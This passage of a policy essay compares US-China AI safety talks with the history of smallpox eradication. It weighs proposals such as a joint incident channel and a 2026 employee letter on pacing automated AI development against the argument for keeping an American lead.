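AI cooperation is further behind on practical help than this suggests, because the American and Chinese governments have exchanged nothing for AI safety as valuable as the Soviet vaccine that India was already receiving. They also lack a goal as clear as zero cases. In these respects the present looks more like 1958, or even 1953, when delegates told Brock Chisholm that nobody knew enough.

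AI has received more attention from national leaders than smallpox did. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in seven months, while health ministries did most of the work on smallpox. The leaders' involvement could produce an agreement quickly, but it could also turn each small dispute into a test of national strength.

To reach the equivalent of 1967, the United States and China would probably need a modest joint task and a budget that does not depend on the outcome of each trade negotiation. The task could be a staffed incident channel with agreed thresholds, or research of the types that rivals can share most safely. An announcement in Miami of who will run the channel and which incidents they must report would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

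The comparison has limits, because the AI talks may not develop as smallpox cooperation did. In 1965, Marcelino Candau, the WHO's director-general, could not know that the intensified eradication programme would begin in 1967. The Geneva talks on AI in 2024 stopped. Money and staff would not guarantee success either, since the malaria eradication programme had both and failed.

Delay would also affect cooperation on AI differently. A great many people died of smallpox in the years lost after 1959, but the vaccine worked just as well in 1967. AI models improve from month to month, so a safety test that the two governments spend five years negotiating could be useless by the time they adopt it. Delay could also help, if researchers discover a method that makes an agreement much easier.

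### What supporters and opponents conclude

Some supporters of closer cooperation argue that it serves American interests. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to attend, but it may make the talks less productive, because Chinese officials who know the Americans are looking for weaknesses have reason to say little. Specialists interviewed by Lim and Kok saw more promise in working on shared problems such as cybersecurity, and in agreeing on procedures for a crisis.

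*Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' letter of July 2026, is more ambitious. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. They wanted governments to be able to slow down together and did not ask the United States to stop alone. Their proposal is closer to the study that the World Health Assembly ordered in 1958 than to the smallpox campaign itself, since the tools for checking a slowdown are still immature.

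Opponents think slowing down would give away an advantage. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent told an interviewer after Shenzhen that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The objection is strong against a one-sided pause but weaker against a joint pause that both countries could verify. An American lead also offers limited protection from the attacks Bessent described. Better American models can help defenders find flaws, but they do not stop a criminal from using a Chinese model that is already available. Chinese developers could make such misuse harder, which is a reason to talk to them.

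The Trump administration accepts part of this argument. It supports the Dialogue, the incident channel and some exchange of testing methods, none of which limits how fast American companies can move. *Pacing the Frontier* also calls for preparations for a slowdown, but the two governments have announced no agreement on those.
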